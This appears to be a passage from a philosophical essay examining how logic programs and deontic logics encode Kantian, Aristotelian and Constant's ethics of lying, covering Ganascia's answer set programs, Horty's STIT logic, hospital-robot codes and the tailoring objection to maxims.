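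It is an unusual consequentialism, though, because the program doesn't add up consequences. Whatever label it is given, it chooses the act whose worst consequence is least bad. Suppose that telling the truth would lead five other people to lie. The program ranks my lie and each of theirs as worse than the other, so it again returns both answers, just as it would if only one other person were going to lie. To make me tell the truth, the programmer would have to rank my lie below everybody else's, which is an agent-relative ranking.

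### The Kantian program

For Kant, Ganascia removes `worse`, `better` and the worst-consequence rules, on the ground that they rest on an implicit theory of value. An act now has to fall under a maxim, and the maxim has to survive being given to everybody:

```
maxim(P,S) :- maxim(me,S).
maxim(me,truth) | -maxim(me,truth).
maxim(me,lie)   | -maxim(me,lie).
:- maxim(me,truth), maxim(me,lie).
untrust(P)  :- maxim(P,lie).
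trust(P)    :- not untrust(P).
ideal_world :- trust(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

The first line universalises, so every person P adopts whatever maxim I adopt. The next three let me adopt either maxim or neither, but not both. Under the last four, nobody can trust a person whose maxim is to lie, and there must be at least one person whom people can trust.

In the conference paper, the seventh line reads `ideal_world :- not trust(P).` both times it appears. The extra `not` reverses the verdict, so lying to the murderer becomes obligatory. Suppose the people are me, Peter and Paul. If I adopt lying, so do they, and nobody is trustworthy. The printed rule makes `ideal_world` true if anyone is untrustworthy, so the answer set in which I lie remains. If I adopt truthfulness, everyone is trustworthy, the solver can't derive `ideal_world`, and the constraint removes the answer set.

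The `not` must be a misprint. Ganascia writes that the rules are meant to ensure that one can trust at least one person, and reports that the program requires telling the truth. Larroque's slides give the corresponding rule without the `not`. With that correction, universal lying leaves nobody to trust, so the constraint removes it, while universal truthfulness passes. Adopting neither maxim also leaves everyone trustworthy, but then I give no answer, which the description of the situation rules out. In the one remaining answer set, I tell the truth.

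Wright reads Ganascia's trust condition as a ban on an outcome. On this reading, Ganascia weighs no other consequence because a lack of trust is "apparently an intolerable consequence" for him. Ganascia's own wording suggests this reading, since he calls a society with a right to lie a nightmare and says that accepting such a right would be catastrophic.

Still, the program isn't act consequentialist, because its verdict doesn't depend on what my lie brings about. The murder doesn't affect the verdict, which would be the same if the truth led to no deaths or to five hundred. The other effects of my particular lie don't matter either. If the programmer deletes the universalising line, I can lie while Peter and Paul remain trustworthy, which satisfies the constraint, so the lie is allowed. Ganascia also tries adding a rule that Peter lies whenever the truth could lead to a murder. Nobody can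 trust Peter any more, but people can trust Paul and me, and I must still tell the truth. He concludes that the program can allow for people lying, and forbids only making a right to lie a rule for everyone.

So it captures the "universal" in Kant's Formula of Universal Law. What it lacks is the contradiction. Kant's borrower fails because his promise couldn't get him the loan if everyone made false ones. Ganascia's rules never connect trust with whether a lie deceives anyone. Someone who dislikes crowds could use the same pattern to prohibit going to the beach:

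```
crowded :- maxim(P,beach).
:- crowded.
```

A world in which everybody goes to the beach is not contradictory. The programmer has described a result of universal adoption that he doesn't like and banned it. The solver treats the absence of trust the same way, so the trust condition bans a bad outcome rather than testing for consistency. A consequentialist who judges rules by what would happen if everyone followed them could run the Kantian program unchanged.

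Wright's objection therefore applies to the Kantian program, though less strongly than to the Aristotelian one. The solver sorts imagined worlds into acceptable and unacceptable by a feature that the programmer chose, but it doesn't weigh outcomes against each other or predict what will happen in the actual world.

The repair would have to make trust in a person depend on what people in general do. Currently, `untrust(P)` follows from P's own maxim. If a programmer just added a rule that a lie works only if people trust the liar, and then banned maxims that don't work, my lie would fail even if everyone else were honest, so universalising the maxim would make no difference.

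If `untrust(P) :- maxim(P,lie).` is deleted, the program permits both answers. This isn't a serious flaw, because the line is a factual claim about whom one can trust, and Kant's argument about promises needs a similar one. A more serious limitation is that the program cannot evaluate theft, or refusing to help, until someone writes down what would happen if everyone did it and then bans the result.

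The journal version, as Wright quotes it, makes universalising a default rule, so each person adopts my maxim unless they already have a different one. Suppose Peter is committed to telling the truth. In the conference version he acquires my lying maxim anyway, nobody can trust him, and my lie fails. Under the journal rule he keeps his own maxim and stays trustworthy. If the program then requires only one trustworthy person, Peter's honesty makes my lie permissible. Negation as failure has limited the universal law to people who have no maxim of their own. Ganascia chose ASP because it handles exceptions, but the universalising rule shouldn't allow any.

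Wright also objects to the test case. On Wright's reading, Kant's 1797 essay is about a legal duty of truthfulness in formal declarations such as testimony, not about what the householder ethically ought to say. If that is right, the corrected program reproduces Kant's answer by applying a test of ethical maxims to a question about law.

### Constant's program

Constant's program brings `worse` back:

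```
principle(P,Q,truth) :- not undeserving(Q,P).
principle(P,Q,lie)   :- undeserving(Q,P).
undeserving(Q,P)     :- worst(tell(P,Q,truth),C),
                        worse(C,tell(P,Q,lie)).
```

P owes Q the truth unless Q doesn't deserve it, and Q doesn't deserve it if the worst consequence of telling Q the truth is worse than lying to Q. With the values that produced a tie in the Aristotelian program, the truth leads to a murder, which is worse than a lie, so the murderer doesn't deserve the truth. Ganascia points out that every answer set now contains the lie, though nobody has specified that lying is better than denouncing a friend. This apparent advance on the Aristotelian program happens because the rule checks whether murder is worse than lying but not whether lying is also worse than murder. If the programmer adds `better(murder,lie).`, the murderer deserves the truth again, although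 nothing about him has changed.

Wright does not extend the charge of consequentialism to this program. He thinks it makes more sense than the other two because it shows how an extra principle can change the verdict. But it relies on a ranking of outcomes as much as the Aristotelian program does. This reliance is partly defensible, because Constant himself held that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others, so harm belongs in the definition of who deserves the truth.

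Constant's principle concerns injury to *others*, but Ganascia's rule applies no matter who gets hurt. Suppose a patient asks his doctor for a diagnosis that will plunge him into despair. If the programmer ranks despair as worse than a lie, then under Ganascia's rule the patient doesn't deserve the truth and the doctor must lie to him. Constant's principle doesn't imply this, because the truth injures only the person who asked for it.

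Wright also notices that the program makes lying compulsory. Constant's principle removes the householder's duty to tell the murderer the truth, but the householder may still choose to tell it. Ganascia's rules produce no answer set in which the householder tells the truth. Adding a rule that keeps the truthful answer available to everyone easily fixes this.

One difference between the Kantian program and Constant's does come from the theories. The predicate for telling has only a speaker in Kant's program, but Constant's adds a listener, because for him whether a lie is wrong depends on whom one tells it to. Ganascia concludes that speech is a public act for Kant and a communication between particular people for Constant. That fits the essay, in which Kant says that the liar wrongs humanity in general and not the murderer. A reader could miss this difference in the prose, but anyone writing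 the program has to notice it to decide how many arguments the predicate should take.

### Ganascia's aims

Ganascia could reply that Wright is holding him to a standard he never adopted. Ganascia says he isn't trying to justify any position on whether morality rests on general principles. In the abstract of *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, he claims only to clarify assumptions and help compare ethical theories rigorously.

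Ganascia also had a practical purpose. Another of his abstracts, *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents*, begins with software secretaries called "elves", one of which rang its owner at three in the morning to report that his ten o'clock flight was delayed. Ganascia wanted more tactful agents. He proposed giving them conflicting rules, such as telling the truth and protecting their owner's privacy, and letting the most specific rule win in each case. A program like Constant's is a reasonable start for that purpose, and it hardly matters whether the program named after Aristotle represents his ethics faithfully.

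The ranking matters a good deal for a rigorous comparison of theories, because the Aristotelian program and Constant's both use `worse`. Comparing their verdicts on the murderer therefore means comparing two ways of using one ranking. Ganascia also suggests using the programs for teaching, but a student who learned Aristotle from them would conclude that he recommended choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The programs are better suited to clarifying assumptions, because they are explicit enough for a reader to find the ranking and change it, and Ganascia pointed out the line on which the Aristotelian verdict depends.

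### Later programs about lying

Nearly two decades later, Ganascia returned to the dispute with three colleagues in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a stylised version of Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangists ask their prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, so he lies and says Madrid. When they press him, he lies again and says the cemetery, where Ramon happens to be, and they find and kill him. The story resembles Kant's story about the friend who slips out of the house unnoticed.

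The program keeps two sets of facts, one for what Pablo believes and one for what is true. It treats an answer as dishonest if Pablo doesn't believe it, so the cemetery answer counts as a lie even though it is correct. This is an improvement on the 2007 programs, in which lying is just a label on an answer. The program would also deal correctly with John, who meant to mislead Sally about the way to work but accidentally told her the truth. But it checks only whether the speaker believes what he says and doesn't represent an intention to deceive.

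The Kantian part consists of two bans:

```
violated(honesty)    :- dishonest(pablo,X).
violated(no_killing) :- kill(Y,pablo,Z).
```

The second applies when Y kills Z because of what Pablo said. Neither ban uses a ranking, and the ban on dishonesty doesn't refer to outcomes. The program uses numerical values elsewhere (−4 for a killing and −3 for other harm), but changing them can't affect either ban. Icard and colleagues have therefore gone further than the 2007 program in removing what Wright objected to.

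They have also removed the universal law test. In Kant's theory, a maxim is the agent's own principle, which the test may accept or reject. Here the "maxims" are finished duties that the programmer supplies, and deleting the two lines would leave no Kantian verdict.

If Pablo can't stay silent, adding the ban on killing to the ban on lying makes all his options impermissible. He must either lie or give an honest answer that he expects to get Ramon killed. Kant didn't think the householder faced a dilemma, because he attributed any harm that follows from the truth to accident. The ban on lying reproduces his verdict only if the ban on killing is left out.

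The 2026 program is more useful for Constant because it separates two versions of his exception. One excuses a lie if the person asking is a murderer, and the other if, going by Pablo's beliefs, honesty would have a lower total value than lying. Under the paper's causal rules, Pablo expects an honest answer to get Ramon killed, which scores −4. If he says the cemetery, he expects the Falangists to find nobody there and punish him for lying, which scores −3. The program therefore excuses the cemetery lie. It also excuses the Madrid lie, which Pablo expects to give him a chance to escape while the Falangists are away searching.

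An earlier version of the work had a different result. *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, a set of slides from March 2025 (Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025), forbids the cemetery lie under the comparative version, on the grounds that honesty would have had the better outcome. That is true only if one goes by where Ramon really was. The slides also require that the person asking not deserve the truth, so a favourable comparison isn't enough to excuse a lie. The 2026 paper drops this requirement and compares only outcomes.

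The two versions give different answers in a new case, where Pablo faces a good friend who has a private motive for killing Ramon but isn't, in the paper's phrase, "a murderer by nature". The version based on the asker's status forbids Pablo to lie to the friend, while the comparative version permits it. Ganascia's 2007 program would also permit the lie, because its definition of "undeserving" depends only on whether the truth leads to a murder, and here it does. According to Icard and colleagues, this case is where Constant's own criterion, under which someone who intends murder loses the right to the truth, differs from one based on consequences.

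They are right that the two can differ, but this case is an awkward illustration. Both versions also forbid Pablo to say anything that he expects to lead to a killing, so under the status version he may neither lie to his friend nor tell him the truth, and has to keep quiet. The friend is protected from lies only because the programmer deleted the fact `murderer(q)`, a predicate that the paper explains as being a murderer by nature. The friend still wants to kill Ramon, so if murderous intent forfeits the right to the truth, he has forfeited it just as the Falangists have.

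## Checking whether the underlying logic ranks outcomes

A program can still rank outcomes after its encoder deletes every penalty and every `worse`, because the logic itself may define "obligatory" by comparing worlds. *Deontic Logic and Ethics* (Nair 2021) discusses a popular view that deontic logic should be neutral between ethical theories. On this view, a logic is defective if it rules out the possibility that lying to the murderer at the door is wrong, since some Kantians think it is. Nair rejects neutrality as a general requirement, but anyone encoding Kant needs at least a logic that allows this lie to be wrong.

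### Obligation as truth in the best worlds

In standard deontic logic, the modeller assigns each world a non-empty set of accessible worlds, and "A is obligatory" is true at a world if A holds in every world accessible from it. The accessible worlds are usually described as the ideal or best ones, but the formal definition doesn't specify what makes them ideal. Nair suggests that a consequentialist could choose the worlds with the most value, a Kantian the worlds where people obey the categorical imperative, and a virtue ethicist the worlds where things are as they would be if we were fully virtuous.

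Nair shows that the consequentialist reading conflicts with standard act consequentialism. His example, from Michael Zimmerman, is a man whose former girlfriend has invited him to her wedding. The best thing he could do is accept and behave himself, and the worst is accept and misbehave. He is able to behave, but if he accepted, he would misbehave. An act consequentialist says that he ought to accept-and-behave, since doing both would have the best outcome, but denies that he ought to accept, since accepting would lead to the worst one. Standard deontic logic can't represent this pair of verdicts, because if he accepts and behaves in all the best worlds, then he accepts in all the best worlds, so he ought to accept.

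Nair concludes that one must check the constraints a semantics imposes as well as find a plausible reading of "ideal". One constraint is that the set of ideal worlds is never empty, so two incompatible acts can't both be obligatory. This fits Kant's reply to Constant, in which the householder faces no dilemma, but not a theory that allows situations in which every available act is wrong.

### Horty's logic of agency

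Standard deontic logic describes what ought to be the case, without mentioning agents. In *Agency and obligation*, Horty (1996) argued that what an agent ought to do is not the same as what it ought to be that the agent does, and he adapted an ordering from decision theory to define what an agent ought to do. His logic belongs to the STIT family, short for "sees to it that". In these logics, an action narrows down the possible histories, or complete courses of events. An agent sees to it that A if A holds in every history that the action leaves open.

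Nair sets out a version of the definition that works when there are finitely many options:

1. Give each history a number for how good it is.
2. Hold fixed what everyone else does. One action weakly dominates another if, whatever the others do, each of its outcomes is at least as good as each of the other action's outcomes.
3. It strictly dominates the other action if the reverse isn't also true.
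4. Call an action optimal if no available action strictly dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

Suppose that I can lie to the murderer or tell him the truth, and that he can act on my answer or give up. If the only thing of value is my friend's survival, the four worlds have these values:

| | Murderer acts on my answer | Murderer gives up |
|---|---|---|
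| **I tell the truth** | 0 (friend dies) | 1 |
| **I lie** | 1 | 1 |

Lying is better if he acts and no worse if he gives up. It strictly dominates telling the truth, so I ought to lie.

Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, calls this logic "Dominance Act Utilitarianism". It is therefore a counterexample to Dyoub and colleagues' claim that deontic logics suit ethical systems based on laws but not consequentialist ones. It differs from ordinary act utilitarianism in using no probabilities and making no prediction about what the agent will do next. In the wedding case, Nair gives accepting and behaving a value of 10, accepting and misbehaving −5, and declining 2. Neither accepting nor declining dominates, so the man has no obligation to do either, or even to avoid accepting and then misbehaving. Horty later dealt with such cases by comparing whole plans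 instead of single choices, which makes accepting and behaving obligatory.

### The hospital robots

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots should perform only actions that are provably permissible under a code chosen by human overseers. They did not favour any ethical theory, so the code could be utilitarian, Kantian or based on divine command. Overseers could also mix theories, using a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a deontological one for mercy killing. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote the codes in Murakami's axiomatisation of Horty's logic.

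Their example has two robots in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after a patient who is on life support but likely to recover. R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. R1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people, and R2 could delay the drug to save money. There are four candidate codes:

| Code | What it requires | Does it prove the best outcome? |
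|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | No |
| J* | J, and R2 delays the drug | No |
| O* | O, and R1 does not end life support | Yes |

The best outcome, written (+!!), is that neither patient is harmed. Delaying the drug alone scores (−), ending life support alone scores (−!), and doing both scores (−!!). Code O fails only because it does not cover R1, so it leaves open whether the first patient dies.

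The proof also assumes that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations, meaning obligations that they are obligated to have. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (Van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) gives axioms for a closely related logic in which every obligation is stringent. In that logic, the assumption would mean that the robots meet all their obligations.

The numbers that Horty's semantics assigns to histories don't enter the proof, because Bringsjord and colleagues encoded the axioms and rules of inference, not the semantics. If anything, the codes contain too little ethical theory. The team describes J as harshly utilitarian, but its only rule is that R1 ought to end life support. The five people who need organs don't appear in it, so a divine command theorist could use the same rule.

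The ranking happens when the prover selects a code. It assumes each code in turn, searches for a proof of (+!!), and selects O* because no other code yields one. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that their plus and minus signs leave open how to measure outcomes. That is true, but a Kantian wouldn't choose a moral code by its outcome on any measure, and this procedure would accept or reject even a Kantian code by its results. The objection no longer applies if the overseers impose O* directly, as Bringsjord and colleagues hope they will.

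### Two logics without a ranking

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not cover cases where someone has already violated a duty. The classic test is a four-sentence puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. In standard deontic logic, the first two of these sentences imply that he ought to tell them and the last two imply that he ought not to, which is a contradiction. The best worlds don't show what he should do once he has failed to go, because he goes in all of them. One remedy is to rank the other worlds as well and look for the best ones in which he stays at home.

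Carmo and Jones avoid a ranking by using a function called ob. It takes a context, which is a set of worlds, and returns the propositions that are obligatory in that context. "A is obligatory given B" is true if A is one of the propositions that ob returns for the worlds where B holds. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, list five conditions on ob, which come to this in words:

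1. Nothing impossible is obligatory.
2. Only the part of a proposition that lies inside the context matters.
3. If it is possible to meet several obligations together in a context, meeting all of them is obligatory.
4. An obligation in a narrow context carries over to a wider one in the form "either we are outside the narrow context or the obligation is met".
5. An obligation survives when the context narrows, as long as it is still possible to meet it.

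None of these conditions refers to value. Benzmüller and colleagues translated Carmo and Jones's logic into higher-order logic, the kind Isabelle uses, by turning each formula into a predicate that is true or false of worlds. They proved that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. "Faithful" in their title means faithful to the logic in this sense, not to any ethical theory. Singh's Kantian axioms build on Carmo and Jones's logic.

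Benzmüller and colleagues describe the logic as immune to Chisholm's puzzle, and the puzzle's four sentences no longer contradict each other. But the five conditions have an unwelcome consequence, and three worlds are enough to show it. In T I tell the truth, in A I lie and apologise, and in N I lie and don't apologise. Suppose that telling the truth is obligatory when the context contains all three worlds.

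- Narrow the context to T and A. I can still tell the truth, so by condition 5 it is still obligatory.
- Widen the context to all three worlds again. By condition 4, "T or N" is obligatory.
- Narrow it to A and N, the worlds in which I have lied. N is still possible, so by condition 5 "T or N" is still obligatory, and by condition 2 this now amounts to N.

So if I have lied, I ought not to apologise. Swapping A and N in the argument shows that I also ought to apologise. A ranking with T first, A second and N third gives the sensible answer, that I ought to apologise, because A is the best of the worlds in which I have lied. Anyone using these conditions to encode duties that arise from wrongdoing should use the prover to check whether the opposite duty also follows.

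Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write obligations as hard constraints, which they call global constraints. If p is obligatory, the program contains `:- not p.`, which removes every answer set without p. If somebody may violate the duty, they add a condition that switches the constraint off. Chisholm's puzzle becomes:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
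:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The first line acts as a constraint requiring Jones to go unless another rule makes `-go` true. The last line does, so the constraint no longer applies. If the program leaves open whether Jones tells his neighbours, the only remaining possibility is that he stays at home and doesn't tell them. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with approaches that order the possible worlds and select the best one, and add that in their own approach "this preference is encoded in the answer set program itself".

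That admission matters when Jones still has a choice. Gupta and colleagues report that if the programmer deletes the last line and leaves open whether Jones goes, the solver finds two acceptable worlds. In one he goes and tells his neighbours, and in the other he does neither. The program doesn't mark the second as worse, so Jones can cancel his duty to go by not going. A duty of truthfulness written this way would lapse whenever the householder lied. The method works better in their longer example, about returning a borrowed car, where the duty lapses because someone has wrecked the car. The plain constraint `:- lie.` can't lapse, but it leaves no answer set once someone has lied.

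### When "best" means "most compliant with duty"

Doing without a ranking is awkward wherever people can violate duties. But a ranking doesn't necessarily make a theory consequentialist, because "best" may only mean "most compliant with duty". A critic could otherwise object that if I ought to do whatever I do in the best worlds, the theory tells me to bring about those worlds.

The murderer's case can test this reply. The table below ranks the same four worlds by duty in three ways. The first gives 1 to a world where everyone does their duty and 0 to any other. The other two subtract a point for each lie and each killing, with either one friend or two in the house. The last row applies Horty's definition.

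| World | Everyone does their duty | Breaches, one friend | Breaches, two friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, murderer acts | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Truth, murderer gives up | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie, murderer acts | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Lie, murderer gives up | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **What I ought to do** | Tell the truth | Tell the truth | No obligation |

The reply works with the first ranking, because telling the truth is better than lying if the murderer gives up and no worse if he acts. So I ought to tell the truth, in the same logic that earlier required me to lie. Van Berkel and Lyon prove a much more general result about a logic that marks certain choices as ideal for each agent and contains no numbers. They show how to turn any model of this logic into one with a utility function while keeping the same formulas true, for example by assigning 1 to worlds where every agent makes an ideal choice and 0 to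 the rest. A utility function in the semantics is therefore no evidence that a theory is consequentialist, since the numbers may only encode duties somebody had already settled.

Researchers' labels reflect this freedom. In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues combine Horty's operator, which they treat as utilitarian, with another that they treat as deontological. They say that both operators rest on preferences between worlds.

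But the reply also means that the encoder does the ethical reasoning outside the logic, because they need the verdicts before ranking any worlds, as with the Footian Procedure.

The reply fails once "most compliant" means "fewest breaches", because other people's breaches then count against my telling the truth. With one friend in the house, I ought to tell the truth. With two, lying leads to fewer breaches if the murderer acts and more if he gives up, so neither answer dominates and I no longer have a duty to tell the truth. The number of potential victims shouldn't affect an absolute ban on lying, so this ranking is consequentialist in the sense that matters here, even though every number in it stands for a duty.

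The all-or-nothing ranking has a different weakness, which is that someone else's wrongdoing can release me from my duty. If the murderer is already certain to act, only the two worlds where he does so are left. Neither is a world where everyone does their duty, so both score 0 and I have no obligation to tell the truth. Van Berkel and Lyon warn that two-valued utilities can cause problems in a logic that includes time, and they let a world's value differ from one moment to the next instead of fixing one value for a whole history.

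A simpler solution for Kant is to make the ranking agent-relative by ranking worlds by the householder's own compliance, giving 1 to both truthful worlds and 0 to both lies. His duty then holds whatever the murderer does and however many friends are hiding. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) has a separate obligation operator for each agent, on the ground that this is "conceptually more faithful" than having only one. *Conflicting Obligations in Multi-agent Deontic Logic* (2006) extends Horty's logic to express what one group ought to do in the interest of another, but the householder needs a ranking based on his own duties, because it makes no difference to Kant whose interests the truth serves.

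## Writing down the maxim and its purpose

Deontic logics derive conclusions from duties they are given. Kant's universal law test is supposed to produce those duties, but it needs a maxim as input, a statement of what the agent is doing and why. Somebody has to write that statement, and the verdict can depend on the wording. Olson's logic forbids murdering a rival candidate to get a job, but Olson concedes that "destroys a collection of cells" is also a true description of the act, and that a maxim worded this way might pass.

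### Three ways to write a maxim

Olson records only an act and its purpose. Singh adds the circumstances, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, use what they call an action plan, which lists the agent's reasons and then the act. Suppose I see watches on open display in a shop and steal one. My maxim would look like this in each form:

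| Form | Maxim |
|---|---|
| Act and purpose | I will steal a watch in order to own it. |
| Circumstances, act and purpose | When a shop leaves its watches unguarded, I will steal one in order to own it. |
| Action plan | I would like a new watch, and I can get away with stealing one, so I will steal it. |

The reasons in an action plan are conditions that the agent regards as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for the act. A purpose has no separate place in the plan and appears as one of these conditions ("I would like a new watch").

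Olson's form leaves out the circumstances, which causes trouble when only the circumstances differ. A surgeon who cuts a patient open to save her life has a different maxim from a murderer who cuts her to get a job, because their purposes differ. But the surgeon's maxim is the same whether the patient agreed to the operation or refused it, because the act and the purpose are the same. Olson deals with this by describing the act as cutting a *willing* patient, which puts the circumstance back in as part of the act.

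Action plans handle such cases well. Suppose you plan to cross the road to catch a bus, if no cars are coming. Hooker and Kim explain that pulling you back when the road is clear violates your autonomy because it interferes with your plan. Pulling you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed doesn't violate your autonomy, because you never planned to cross in front of a car.

### The generalization principle

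Hooker and Kim's version of the universal law test starts from the idea that a good reason is good for anybody to whom it applies. If I take certain reasons to justify my act, I must take them to justify the same act by everyone else who has them. An action plan therefore passes only if I can rationally believe that my reasons could still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted as I do. In symbols:

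`◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) )`

Here `C(a)` means that the reasons apply to agent `a`, and `A(a)` means that `a` performs the act. The part beginning with `∀x` means that everyone adopts the same plan. `P` stands for "it is physically possible that", and `◇` for "`a` can rationally believe that".

The watch thief fails this test. Many customers would like a new watch and could get away with stealing one. If they all stole one, the shop would lock its watches under glass and install a security system. The thief could then no longer get away with it, which was one of his reasons for stealing, so this is closer to a contradiction than Ganascia's ban on a world without trust.

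The verdict depends on how shops respond to theft, a fact that the programmer supplies in Hooker and Kim's paper. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) proposes taking such facts from data. The generalization principle yields a "test proposition" for each action plan, and observation settles whether it is true. For the theft, researchers could ask shop owners what they would do if stealing became widespread. For a plan to use an ambulance's siren on every trip, they could find out whether drivers would start to ignore sirens. Kim and colleagues limit observation to this role because people's behaviour can show whether a condition set by an ethical principle holds, but not what is right.

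The weak point is the word "possible". In another example from Kim and colleagues, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. They argue that the first driver may brake without violating the second driver's autonomy, because it is possible, even if improbable, that the cars won't collide. By the same standard, the thief can believe it possible that shops would leave their watches out however many people stole them, so his theft passes. A survey of shop owners can't rule this out, because it would only show what they would probably do. Kim and colleagues say they borrow logical notation without defining a deductive system or a semantics, so the formula alone doesn't resolve the question. An encoder who wants their verdict on theft should replace "physically possible" with something like "reasonable to expect".

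The result also depends on the thief's reasons. A brazen thief who doesn't care about being caught steals only because he wants a watch. If theft were widespread, he would still have that reason and could still smash the glass. He therefore passes the generalization principle, while the cautious thief fails it. He may still violate Hooker and Kim's two other principles, which concern autonomy and utility, but the generalization principle is the one closest to Kant's universal law.

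### When my name is John Doe

Anyone who can add circumstances to a maxim can keep adding them until it passes. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone adopted this maxim, only people called John Doe would lie. There are few of them, so people would still believe what they hear, and John Doe would get his money. The maxim passes, although he is doing what any other liar does. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection.

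Singh accepts the objection as a limitation of the system, but the code doesn't permit John Doe to lie. It treats a circumstance as a statement about a whole world, not about a particular person. Universalizing the maxim therefore gives "whenever *my* name is John Doe, *everyone* lies", and then nobody believes the lie. Singh's proof that lying is prohibited holds under any circumstances.

The code gets this right only because it can't express the maxim properly, and it mishandles innocent maxims for the same reason. It turns "When I am a surgeon, I will operate on people to save their lives" into a law under which everyone operates whenever I am a surgeon, which would save few lives. Hooker and Kim's `C(x)` avoids the mistake by applying the conditions to each person separately, but this also allows the John Doe maxim to pass again.

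Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims because of the tailoring objection, and hopes to find a safe way of including them later. Leaving them out creates the difficulty with the unwilling patient. It also doesn't fully prevent tailoring, since somebody can tailor the description of the act too, as in the "collection of cells" example.

Singh considers allowing only morally relevant circumstances, which would exclude John Doe's name, but this needs a definition of moral relevance that Singh doesn't have. Another of Singh's examples shows that the choice of circumstances can change the verdict. Some critics worry that Kant's test would forbid a man to marry a man, because if all men did so, sexual reproduction would stop. Kantians often reply that the critics have misstated the maxim, which should begin "When I love a man" instead of "When I am a man". The act and the purpose stay the same,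 and the new maxim passes. Singh defends the change by pointing out that people generally marry for love, not solely because of their partner's gender. This is a good defence, but it relies on knowledge of marriage that the program doesn't contain.

Hooker and Kim require an action plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. They imagine an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss and uses his siren to get through heavy traffic. The plan "use the siren when traffic makes me late for my boss" passes the generalization principle, because this rarely happens, so he could still get away with it if every driver did the same. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children, his real reason is that he needs to be on time. That more general plan fails because the city would crack down if every driver followed it. Similarly, John Doe would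 presumably lie for money under any other name, so his name isn't one of his reasons.

This is the most promising remedy because it replaces a question about moral relevance with a factual question about the agent. But that fact is hard to establish because it concerns what he would do in situations that haven't arisen, and Hooker and Kim leave it to people to identify the right plan. The rule also works only against agents who misstate their reasons. If a driver really would misuse the siren only for his boss, his plan is narrow and, by Hooker and Kim's own account, passes.

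Other philosophers think that choosing the right description takes moral training or judgment. Sanwoolu (2025) discusses an example from Jonathan Dancy, who argues that we can use Kant's test to judge a finished maxim but not to form one. In his example, causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment, unless the court convicted the person unjustly. The test doesn't settle which of these facts belong in the maxim. Barbara Herman answers that moral education teaches us "rules of moral salience", which draw our attention to the features that matter. An encoder who adopted this answer would first have to write down what that education teaches, but much of the appeal of the universal law test was that it seemed to need so little moral input.

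Sanwoolu prefers an account in which a person uses practical judgment to revise a maxim in light of the case. Suppose I have promised Toby $5,000 under duress. I start from the maxim of always keeping promises, notice the duress, and revise the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress. I then test the new maxim, and it passes. This is a believable description of how a sensible person thinks, but it isn't yet a procedure anyone could program. John Doe could also revise his maxim until it passes, and the only difference between his revision and mine is that mine was guided by good judgment.

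### Where the purpose comes from

Olson's and Singh's systems use whatever purpose the user enters. Programs that encode the ban on using people merely as means can also take an agent's aims as given. The verdict can depend on the purpose. For example, Singh's system forbids a falsehood if its purpose requires somebody to believe it but permits one told as a joke, so a liar can get a lie permitted by claiming it was a joke.

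Declared purposes are also a poor way to represent acting from duty. Olson's logic can record that Kant's self-interested shopkeeper charges fair prices to keep his customers. It can't record the motive of a shopkeeper who acts from duty in the same way, because a purpose must be a plain statement about the world, without the operator for "obligatory", and the act must cause it to be true. The user could invent a predicate such as `duty_done`, but then the two shopkeepers would differ only in a label the user had supplied.

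Someone encoding Kant's ethics can reply that the universal law test is about which acts are permissible, while Kant used the shopkeeper to discuss moral worth. Charging a fair price is permissible whether the shopkeeper does it from duty or from self-interest, so a program that only permits and forbids acts doesn't need to distinguish the two motives. The reply is sound, but such a program leaves out the part of Kant's ethics that concerns motives.

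Hooker and Kim come a little closer to capturing the reasons for an action when a machine runs on action plans. The machine acts when the listed conditions hold, so citing them accurately explains what it did, and deleting one changes its behaviour. But shopkeepers with different motives could all write the rule "if a customer asks the price, quote the standard one", so the rule still doesn't show why a shopkeeper wrote it.

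### Whether a machine can have a maxim

Some philosophers object that a machine can't have a maxim. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, start from Kant's view that "ought" applies only to someone who could do otherwise. A holy will is under no imperatives because it necessarily does what is right, and animals aren't moral agents because instinct determines what they do. A machine carries out commands that a programmer chose in order to please its users. They conclude that it has neither free will nor choice, and that its best behaviour only conforms to duty, like that of Kant's self-interested shopkeeper.

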